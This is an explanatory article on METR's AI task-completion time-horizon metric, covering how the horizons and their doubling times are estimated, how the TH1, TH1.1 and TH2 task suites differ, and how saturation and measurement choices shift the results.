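# What Doubling Rates in AI Task-Horizon Metrics Do and Do Not Imply

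## What is a time horizon, and what does it mean for it to double?

A time horizon measures how long a task an artificial intelligence (AI) system can complete, based on the time a skilled human needs for it. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes such a person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

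The chart of that trend soon spread beyond AI evaluation researchers. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who see it as a sign that machines will soon be able to do most skilled human work, safety advocates who see it as evidence of coming catastrophe, and company heads who have changed strategy because of it. METR's own staff have been more careful. Sydney Von Arx, a METR researcher, complained to MIT Technology Review, in a remark that Thompson repeats, of people "reading too much into the graph". Much of the misreading arises because the unit on the vertical axis looks like ordinary clock time but is not.

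Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the share a model gets right. As models improve, the leading ones eventually solve nearly all of the tasks, and the score no longer separates them. This is called saturation. Because each benchmark covers a narrow band of difficulty, none spans the whole range from the simple language puzzles of the 2010s to today's programming projects. David Rein, a co-author of METR's study, explained in episode 47 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk, that the team wanted one vertical axis for the whole period and chose the time tasks take humans.

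METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the study, says it measured tasks by length rather than by some more direct measure of difficulty because AI systems seemed to struggle with stringing many actions together more than they lacked the knowledge for any single step. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected to Rein that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving an easy differential equation, for someone who knows how. The two tasks get the same length, even though the second is harder in an obvious sense. Rein accepted this and said it was roughly the intention. Models could already answer olympiad questions that very few people can, but still failed at errands not much harder than booking a flight. He suggested, while calling the idea speculative, that a scale that factors out expertise might capture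 what the models were missing, something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

### The original study

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, a benchmark of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning problems, supplied 97 tasks lasting from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each. Kwa, West and colleagues wrote the other 66, called software atomic actions (SWAA), which are single steps of one to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password. They needed these because the oldest models could not complete longer tasks. A program scores every task. This suite is now called TH1; METR replaced it with TH1.1 in January 2026 and TH2 in November 2026.

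| Human time | Example task from the original suite |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster on a graphics processor |

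METR then paid professionals, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks and recorded how long they took. The baseliners worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years of experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the HCAST tasks, they used the same computing environment as the AI systems and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR's own employees did the very short tasks, on a web page built to time them accurately. The study draws on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. For 21 HCAST tasks without usable human data, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

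A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times baseliners took in successful attempts. If one baseliner takes one hour and another takes nine, the geometric mean is three hours (the square root of one times nine), while the ordinary average is five. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with a few people taking far longer than the rest, and because it predicted the models' success better. The RE-Bench tasks instead gave every baseliner eight hours to score as high as possible, so each task counts as eight hours long and the average human score is the pass mark.

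These times are less reliable than they look. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, the baseliners whose recordings the team reviewed spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The average also excludes failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. A task that most people fail but one lucky or gifted person completes will therefore look shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues excluded failures partly because many had little to do with difficulty, since the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to another task. For the same reason, they regard the time horizon they computed for the baseliners as artificially low. It was about an hour and a half, although the baseliners had up to eight hours per task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,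 2026) put the failed attempts back in, which raised model horizons by 28 to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

Kwa and colleagues then tested AI agents. An AI agent is a language model together with a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, they counted a run as a success if it reached a threshold meant to represent human performance. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could not take in enough text to use the scaffold, so they gave it zero on everything outside the short tasks. They thought this fair because the much stronger GPT-3 actually scored zero there.

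### The success curve

For each model the study now had a set of tasks, each with a human time and a success rate. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve through these points, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time of a task, p(t) is the model's estimated chance of completing it, and h and b are two numbers chosen to fit the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, the denominator is 2, and the chance of success is 50%. So h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, b, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

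For a model with a two-hour horizon and a steepness, b, of 0.8, a 30-minute task has a t/h of 0.25. Raising that to the power 0.8 gives about 0.33, so the chance of success is 1/1.33, or 75%. On an eight-hour task, t/h is 4, which raised to the same power is about 3.03, so the chance is 25%. Success declines slowly as tasks get longer, with the same model reaching 90% only on tasks of under eight minutes but still completing one in ten tasks that take a person 31 hours. With a much larger b, the model would solve nearly every task below two hours and fail nearly every task above it, but the measured curves do not look like that. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a b between about 0.8 and 1.

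This is why a model will still fail some tasks that people finish in much less time than its horizon. The research group Epoch AI makes the same point, noting that the horizon comes from fitting a curve.

METR groups similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so nine crosswords count as much as three unrelated tasks. METR (2026) also explains that each model's h and b depend only on that model's results. Item response theory, the branch of educational testing from which the method borrows, estimates a question's difficulty from how all the test-takers did on it. METR instead bases difficulty on how long a task takes humans. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the estimates for earlier ones, provided the tasks and their human times stay the same.

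METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. The original data broadly support this, since human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates across all the models. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed the assumption for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Outside that range, the relationship was close to linear.

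### What doubles

The last step of the study plots each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o1 reached about 39 minutes, and its o3, released in April 2025, reached about 110. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon grew by a factor of 3,300, or between eleven and twelve doublings, in a little over six years.

METR draws its trend on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two minutes is as tall as the step from one hour to two hours. An ordinary axis tall enough for 110 minutes would squash two seconds and one minute together at the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, something that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line, and the line is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. METR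 (2026) repeated the long-run fit with the TH1.1 suite and reported 196 days, though growth since 2024 appears to have been faster.

A horizon that doubles every n months grows by a factor of 2^(12/n) in a year. For a doubling time of seven months, that is 2^1.71, or about 3.3. For 3.6 months, it is about ten. The difference is small over a few months, but after two years the horizon has grown about elevenfold with the seven-month doubling time and about a hundredfold with the 3.6-month one.

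An error in the doubling time changes a forecast much more than an error in the horizon itself. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, o1's horizon has to grow from 39 minutes to a working month of 167 hours. That is about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the 218-day doubling time they use. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

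We can use the success curve to work out what a doubling means for someone who gives a model a task. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h/t)^b. Doubling h therefore multiplies the odds by 2^b on a task of any length, which is about 1.74 when b is 0.8.

| Human time of the task | Chance of success, horizon of 2 hours | Chance of success, horizon of 4 hours |
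|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 75% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 64% | 75% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 64% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 36% |

Each figure in the right-hand column matches the figure one row higher in the middle column. The model with the longer horizon succeeds as often on four-hour tasks as the other does on two-hour tasks, and it does somewhat better on any given task. METR found that the human time at which the fitted curve passes through 50% doubles about every seven months. Press reports tend to put this more strongly. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) credits METR with the finding that AI is "getting twice as good" over that period.

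### Whose hours?

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to two hours of unattended work by the machine. Confusing the two is the most common mistake, and METR (2026), a note on the measure's limitations by one of the study's main authors, lists it first. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nor does running for eight hours show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon, since a person might finish the same task in much less time.

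Hours also do not add up across separate tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because they could be split among a thousand people or a thousand copies of a model. The long tasks METR has in mind are hard to split. Its example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

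A task's measured length also depends on who does it. The baseliners knew their field but had no prior context for each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors rather than to people who already know the project. Kwa and colleagues had both maintainers and outside baseliners work on a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The baseliners took five to 18 times as long. One issue, which asked for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer about five minutes and a baseliner 93. The three models tested failed it in all 30 runs, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but much less so for one that takes an hour and a half. The models generally did about as well on these issues as the baseliners' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

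On those issues, then, work that took a baseliner two hours would have taken a maintainer between seven and 24 minutes. The sample is far too small to give a general conversion rate, and there is also an effect in the opposite direction, because METR's baseliners are probably more skilled than the average software engineer and would outperform that engineer on a project new to both. But METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

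## How is the doubling time estimated, and how firm is it?

The doubling time comes from the slope of the straight line that METR fits through successive models' horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, describes this step as an ordinary least-squares regression, the standard way of drawing a line through scattered points. The line has the form

log₂ h = a + m/d

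where h is a model's horizon and m is the number of months from a fixed starting date to its release. The regression picks the a and d that bring the line as close as possible to the points. When m grows by d, the right-hand side grows by 1, and adding 1 to log₂ h doubles h. So d is the doubling time in months.

The success curves don't use release dates, so, as Fithian points out, the exponential growth is an empirical finding and not built into the method. The growth also doesn't depend on the logistic shape of the curves. A participant in the discussion of shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) noted that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still produce an exponential trend.

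METR fits the trend only to models that set a new record when they came out, which were 17 of the 33 models tested on TH1 and 11 of 14 on TH1.1. Leaving out the weaker models makes sense for measuring what the best available AI can do, but it leaves few points to fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried three alternatives. One used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best result available on each day, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. One of these held the value flat between records, and the other joined the records with straight lines. Epoch AI's main conclusions were the same with all three.

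### From seven months to 3.6

The start date and the task suite make more difference. METR published these doubling times when it released TH1.1 in January 2026, with 95% confidence intervals for some of them:

| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, with TH1 horizons for the models before 2023 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
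| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

On TH1.1, starting the window in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time, which raises yearly growth from less than fourfold to about seventeenfold. Changing the task suite shortens the doubling time by about a fifth in the two later windows and doesn't change it in the longest one.

The agreement over the longest window is weaker evidence than it looks, because both fits use the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR did not rerun these models on the new suite because that would have required substantial changes to the scaffold. Points at the far end of a line have the most influence on its slope, so sharing these points makes the two estimates more likely to agree.

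METR built TH1.1 by adding 73 tasks to the original 170, removing 15 and revising 53. The new tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the original study. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

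These changes made the trend line steeper by lowering the estimates for earlier models and raising those for later ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The new doubling time falls inside the old confidence interval, but METR warns against taking much reassurance from that, because the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

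METR's original report had already mentioned a possible faster pace since 2024, with a doubling every three to five months, based on six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the TH1.1 release. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, compared with about 210 days historically. Few models set records in any one year, so estimates for single years can easily differ from METR's figures for longer windows.

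TH1.1 soon ran short of tasks that the best models could not do. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Drawing on these results and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, METR judged the model consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) introduced TH2 and estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, across TH1.1 and TH2. That lies between TH1.1's figures for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as far longer than those in the original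 suite and in some cases more open-ended. The summary also gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. The original figure was seven months, and four is closer to TH1.1's figure for models since 2023. Such errors are easy to make when a doubling time is quoted without its start date and suite.

### Why the slope is firmer than the level

The horizons themselves are much less certain than the trend through them. These are some of METR's estimates in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals:

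| Model | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The additional long tasks in TH1.1 reduced the uncertainty at the top end. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. But the uncertainty was large again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate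 literally.

METR computes the intervals by resampling, as its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. It draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the success curve. It repeats this process to see how much the horizon varies. Drawing whole tasks matters because repeated attempts at one task provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Fithian found that the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

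METR resamples for each model separately, so two neighbouring models can have widely overlapping intervals even when one clearly does better on the same tasks. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and all the models are tested on the same ones. If those tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's estimated horizon will be too high.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If METR's human times were all half what they should be, every horizon would also be half what it should be. Every point on the logarithmic chart would then be one doubling too low, which would lower the trend line without changing its slope.

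ErnestScribbler tested how well this holds for errors in human time. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although it usually comes from only about four attempts. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through both fits and allowed for failed attempts and tasks that no baseliner completed. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

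A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so with a 3.6-month doubling time it shifts the forecast date for models reaching a fixed horizon by a little over four months. The 28 to 47% rise from counting failed baselines shifts that date by between one and two months.

The choice between geometric and arithmetic means has a similar effect. If the logarithms of people's completion times follow a bell curve, and the factor of 2.3 is one standard deviation, then the arithmetic mean is about 1.4 times the geometric mean. Switching to arithmetic means would add about half a doubling to every horizon without changing the slope, provided that people's times vary by the same factor on long tasks as on short ones. If they vary more on long tasks, the switch would increase long horizons more than short ones and make the trend look faster.

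Software can also shift the level. METR moved from Vivaria, its own testing system, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, and compared the two on the TH1 tasks. The horizon of o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. On the TH1.1 tasks, the three models METR ran on both systems scored almost the same. METR also found that its fitting program had been adding an unintended penalty term to the regression, and removed the term in March 2026. A horizon quoted to the minute can therefore depend on when someone looked it up. The original study's 110 minutes for o3 matches neither figure in the table.

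### Errors that grow with task length

Errors in measured human time bias the doubling time if they affect long tasks differently from short ones. Suppose the measured time is proportional to the true time raised to some power g. If g is 1, measured times are all off by the same factor and the slope is correct. If g is 1.1, the ratio of measured to true time rises with task length, so the line is 10% too steep and the true doubling time is 10% longer than the one METR reports. If g is below 1, horizons are growing faster than the chart shows.

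ErnestScribbler suggests one possible error of this kind, which is that stronger baseliners may have worked on METR's harder tasks. They would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones, making the harder tasks look too short. In that case g would be below 1 and the reported doubling time would be too long. ErnestScribbler could not test this without knowing which baseliner did which task, and has asked METR for the data.

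Estimated times are another candidate. METR had usable baseline times for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that last eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Across the whole suite, according to Fithian, 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The estimates are therefore concentrated among the longest tasks, where the newest models' time horizons fall. They could be too low, if an expert overlooks the faults that turn a one-day job into a three-day one, or too high, if the expert allows for more trouble than a good engineer would have.

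Suppose errors in the long tasks have doubled the measured horizon of Opus 4.5, so that it is really 160 minutes and not 320, while the early models' horizons are correct. From GPT-2's two seconds, the horizon has then grown by 12.2 doublings instead of 13.2, and the average doubling time is 8% longer. From GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, it has grown by 5.5 doublings instead of 6.5, and the doubling time is 18% longer. The same error changes the recent rate about twice as much because it is spread over fewer doublings.

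ErnestScribbler's 10% limit therefore covers only one source of error, on a fixed set of tasks. Replacing TH1 with TH1.1 changed the recent doubling time by about twice that much. Moving the start date had a larger effect still, and whether the later start is justified depends on whether something really changed in 2024.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The individual horizons suggest that growth sped up after GPT-4o. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023. GPT-4o, released 14 months later, had a horizon of about five minutes on the same suite, an increase of about half a doubling. By November 2025, 18 months later, Opus 4.5 had reached 320 minutes. That is six doublings, or one every three months, close to METR's figure of 89 days for models since 2024. A trend line that begins in 2024 starts at the end of a period of slow growth, which is part of why it is so steep.

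Epoch AI looked for the same change in four measures of AI capability. One was METR's horizon on TH1.1, and another was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score fitted from many benchmarks. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the early models, checked its predictions against later ones, then added another observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by the size of their prediction errors over the following six months. A curve that bends to fit past data does badly on this test if the bend does not continue.

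Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others, gave the best predictions for the horizon, the ECI and the mathematics index. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long series of written steps before they answer, and OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Their performance jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as that of the other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate. Moss found a similar problem with TH1.1, where four trend shapes fitted the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

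WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. AI companies had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results and works best where a program can check them. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check. If this explanation is right, the acceleration is real but may be limited to easily checked work. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

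Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, offers a different explanation, that the ECI and the horizon sped up together because they share a measurement flaw. Benchmark writers choose tasks that distinguish current models from one another, so the tests change along with the models. If a new test covers a narrower range of real difficulty than the old one, a small improvement in the models produces a large rise in the score. Statistical methods can correct for this only by assuming that scores on every benchmark rise with capability along a curve of the same shape, which Lewis doubts.

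The trend line for time horizons can bend where an easy set of tasks joins a harder one, even if models improve at a constant rate. For example, each doubling of the time a task takes humans might make it one step harder for an AI in the easy set, but only half a step harder in the hard set. Models that improve by one step every six months would then double their horizons every six months on the easy tasks and every three months on the hard ones.

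Epoch AI's results fit this account better than they first appear to. The three measures that accelerated all combine sets of tasks of different difficulty. The mathematics index, for example, runs from a benchmark of school competition problems to FrontierMath, which contains research-level ones. The measure that did not accelerate comes from a single benchmark. With only four measures, this pattern could be chance, and it doesn't rule out the explanation based on training. But it does mean that agreement among the three is not strong evidence against Lewis.

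Among METR's tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly harder for AIs. As a result, Fithian calculates, going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through most of this range between GPT-4 and o1, just when the trend seems to have steepened. The small differences in difficulty also make the starting point of the faster growth uncertain. In Fithian's reanalysis, the horizons of several models in the two-to-15-minute range changed substantially, some by enough to fall outside METR's 95% intervals, while those of the strongest models hardly changed.

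The band is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, though. Fithian also estimated each model's ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is an exact match). Any bend in METR's trend therefore also appears in the ability scores, so mislabelled human times cannot be its main cause. This only partly answers Lewis, because the scores come from the same tasks and rely on the same kind of assumption about the shape of the curve.

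The evidence makes a real speed-up in programming and mathematics more likely than not, since the apparent speed-up coincides with a large and well-known change in how companies train models. The size of the speed-up is much less certain because nearly all the models with long horizons are reasoning models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new training from that of the harder tasks.

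TH2 gives some evidence that the 89-day figure did not come from a few lucky results near the top of TH1.1. If it had, the pace should have dropped once METR added longer tasks. The new doubling time of 3.6 months is somewhat slower than 89 days, but still nearly twice as fast as the original seven months. TH2 adds little evidence about 2024 itself, because its new long tasks are too hard for the models that came before the bend. A model with a four-minute horizon and a typical success curve would complete fewer than one in a hundred tasks that take a person 30 hours. The 3.6-month figure also comes from joining two suites, and Fithian cautions that there is no reason to expect the relation between human time and difficulty to stay the same for longer tasks.

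## How do task choice and saturation shape the curve?

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Weeks after releasing TH1.1, METR (2026) described it as "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February and wrote that measuring stronger models would require even longer tasks.

Saturation looks different on a time horizon chart than on an ordinary benchmark. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, and the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A time horizon has no such maximum, so estimates keep rising as models come close to solving every task in the suite, but the confidence intervals become so wide that the estimates mean little.

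### Measuring past the longest task

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. In the logistic model, the information a task provides about h is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the AI's chance of completing it, so a task the AI completes 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth as much information as one it completes half the time. Most of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 therefore provide little information about h for a model that can do many hours of work. Only five of them take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page, and none takes more than 30.

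Suppose a model completes 95% of one-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks in the suite are five that take 16 hours. If the model completes two of the five, a curve fitted to the two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 11 hours. Three successes give 25 hours, and four give about 190. With five, the curve doesn't fall, so there is no 50% horizon. Once a model completes more than half of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on how quickly success would fall on tasks longer than any in the suite.

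METR's actual fit uses many more tasks, but its estimates for the strongest models are similarly sensitive. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

That 14.5-hour estimate was METR's first for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026 with a 95% confidence interval of six to 98 hours. In March, METR removed the unintended penalty term from its fitting program, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The penalty grew with the square of b, the steepness of the success curve, so it made every curve a little too flat. If a model does well on most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long. For a weak model, it makes the horizon too short. METR reports that the correction lowered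 the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

Both intervals extend much further up than down. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower bound of the corrected interval, and the upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate. Opus 4.6 completed enough tasks to rule out a short horizon, but there are too few hard tasks to rule out a very long one. Lee points out that the estimate was about twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether the increase was a real acceleration or a statistical artefact.

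The recent trend depends heavily on which horizon estimate is used for Opus 4.6. GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes in May 2024. If Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon doubled every 2.9 months. The bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, and the top gives 2.2 months.

### A better record and a shorter horizon

METR also found that Opus 4.6 would have had a shorter estimated horizon if it had done better on easy tasks. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the estimate fell by a quarter, from 12 hours to nine.

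The fitting program looks for the curve that makes the observed results most probable, so a failure counts heavily against a curve that predicted almost certain success. If a curve gives the model a 99.9% chance on a task and the model fails, the penalty is −ln(0.001), or about 6.9. That is about ten times the penalty for failing a task with a predicted chance of 50%, which is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a flatter curve reduces the penalty for this because it predicts less certain success on short tasks. But the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so making it flatter for short tasks also makes it flatter for long ones, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

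For example, if a model completes 60% of six-hour tasks, its odds of success are 1.5 and its horizon is 6 × 1.5^(1/b) hours, which is about 12 hours if b is 0.6 and nine if b is 1. These numbers are close to those for Opus 4.6. Results on tasks of 50 or 100 hours would have prevented the problem by showing where the far end of the curve should be, but TH1.1 has no such tasks. METR found a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, which was then the model closest to the suite's upper limit.

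So a model's horizon can be longer partly because it makes careless mistakes on short tasks. One remedy is to give all models the same slope, b, so that more successes mean a longer horizon. METR tested this and about ten other curves on task families left out of the fit, and the shared slope predicted results best. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and also found that the shared slope predicted better than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. The shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours.

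The table shows what several reasonable choices do to the estimate for this one model:

| Analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published estimate | 14 h 30 min |
| Penalty term removed | 11 h 59 min |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
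| Public tasks left out and adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

All of these figures lie within METR's 95% interval, although the last barely does. But all the alternatives are lower than the 12-hour estimate, which suggests that METR's standard method overestimates the horizon of a model this close to the upper end of the task range.

The adjustment for errors in human times addresses the tendency of the largest values in any noisy list to be overestimates. Some of the longest tasks in the suite are there because someone overestimated how long they take. METR calculates that 80% of its experts' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, so a six-hour task could easily be recorded as taking 20 hours, and a model that completed it would get too much credit. To gauge the effect, METR added further random errors to the human times, measured how much the horizons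 rose, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no errors. It puts little weight on the exact result and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

METR found no substantial effect of this kind on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so the errors also make the recent trend look modestly steeper. Lowering Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes removes about two thirds of a doubling and lengthens the average doubling time since GPT-4o by about 10%.

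Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public. Excluding them changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, whose five machine learning problems are all public. On one problem, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, success rates rose from 25–50% for Opus 4.5 to 86–100% for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on these problems, and METR found no sign of memorisation in some simple checks. The model is also unusually good at this type of problem, in which the goal is to make a program run faster or score higher. METR therefore thinks the scores are probably genuine. If so, the drop shows how much a few problems of one type can affect the result. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about 1.3 doublings on the full suite, but a little over half a doubling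 without the public tasks.

### The 16-hour limit

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable" with the current tasks. METR gave the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert reports that the underlying data file gives 17.4 hours, but the notice is a good reason not to rely on that extra precision. The current set has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, which is too few to distinguish a model with a 17-hour horizon from one with a 40-hour horizon.

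Adding longer tasks would solve the problem in principle, but having people attempt them is expensive. METR pays its baseliners at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR's usual four or so attempts per task would cost $32,000, even if every baseliner succeeded. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part. Nguyen and Fithian thought in October 2026 that extending the benchmark past 30 hours would be difficult. The next month, METR introduced TH2 in response to TH1.1's saturation, though Kinniment and colleagues still described the relevant capabilities in their title as "getting harder to measure".

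### Tasks that models may soon solve

Even with enough long tasks, the horizon would depend on which ones METR chose. METR acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. It tries to make the tasks equally fair to humans and models, but accepts that choosing tasks this way could introduce a bias.

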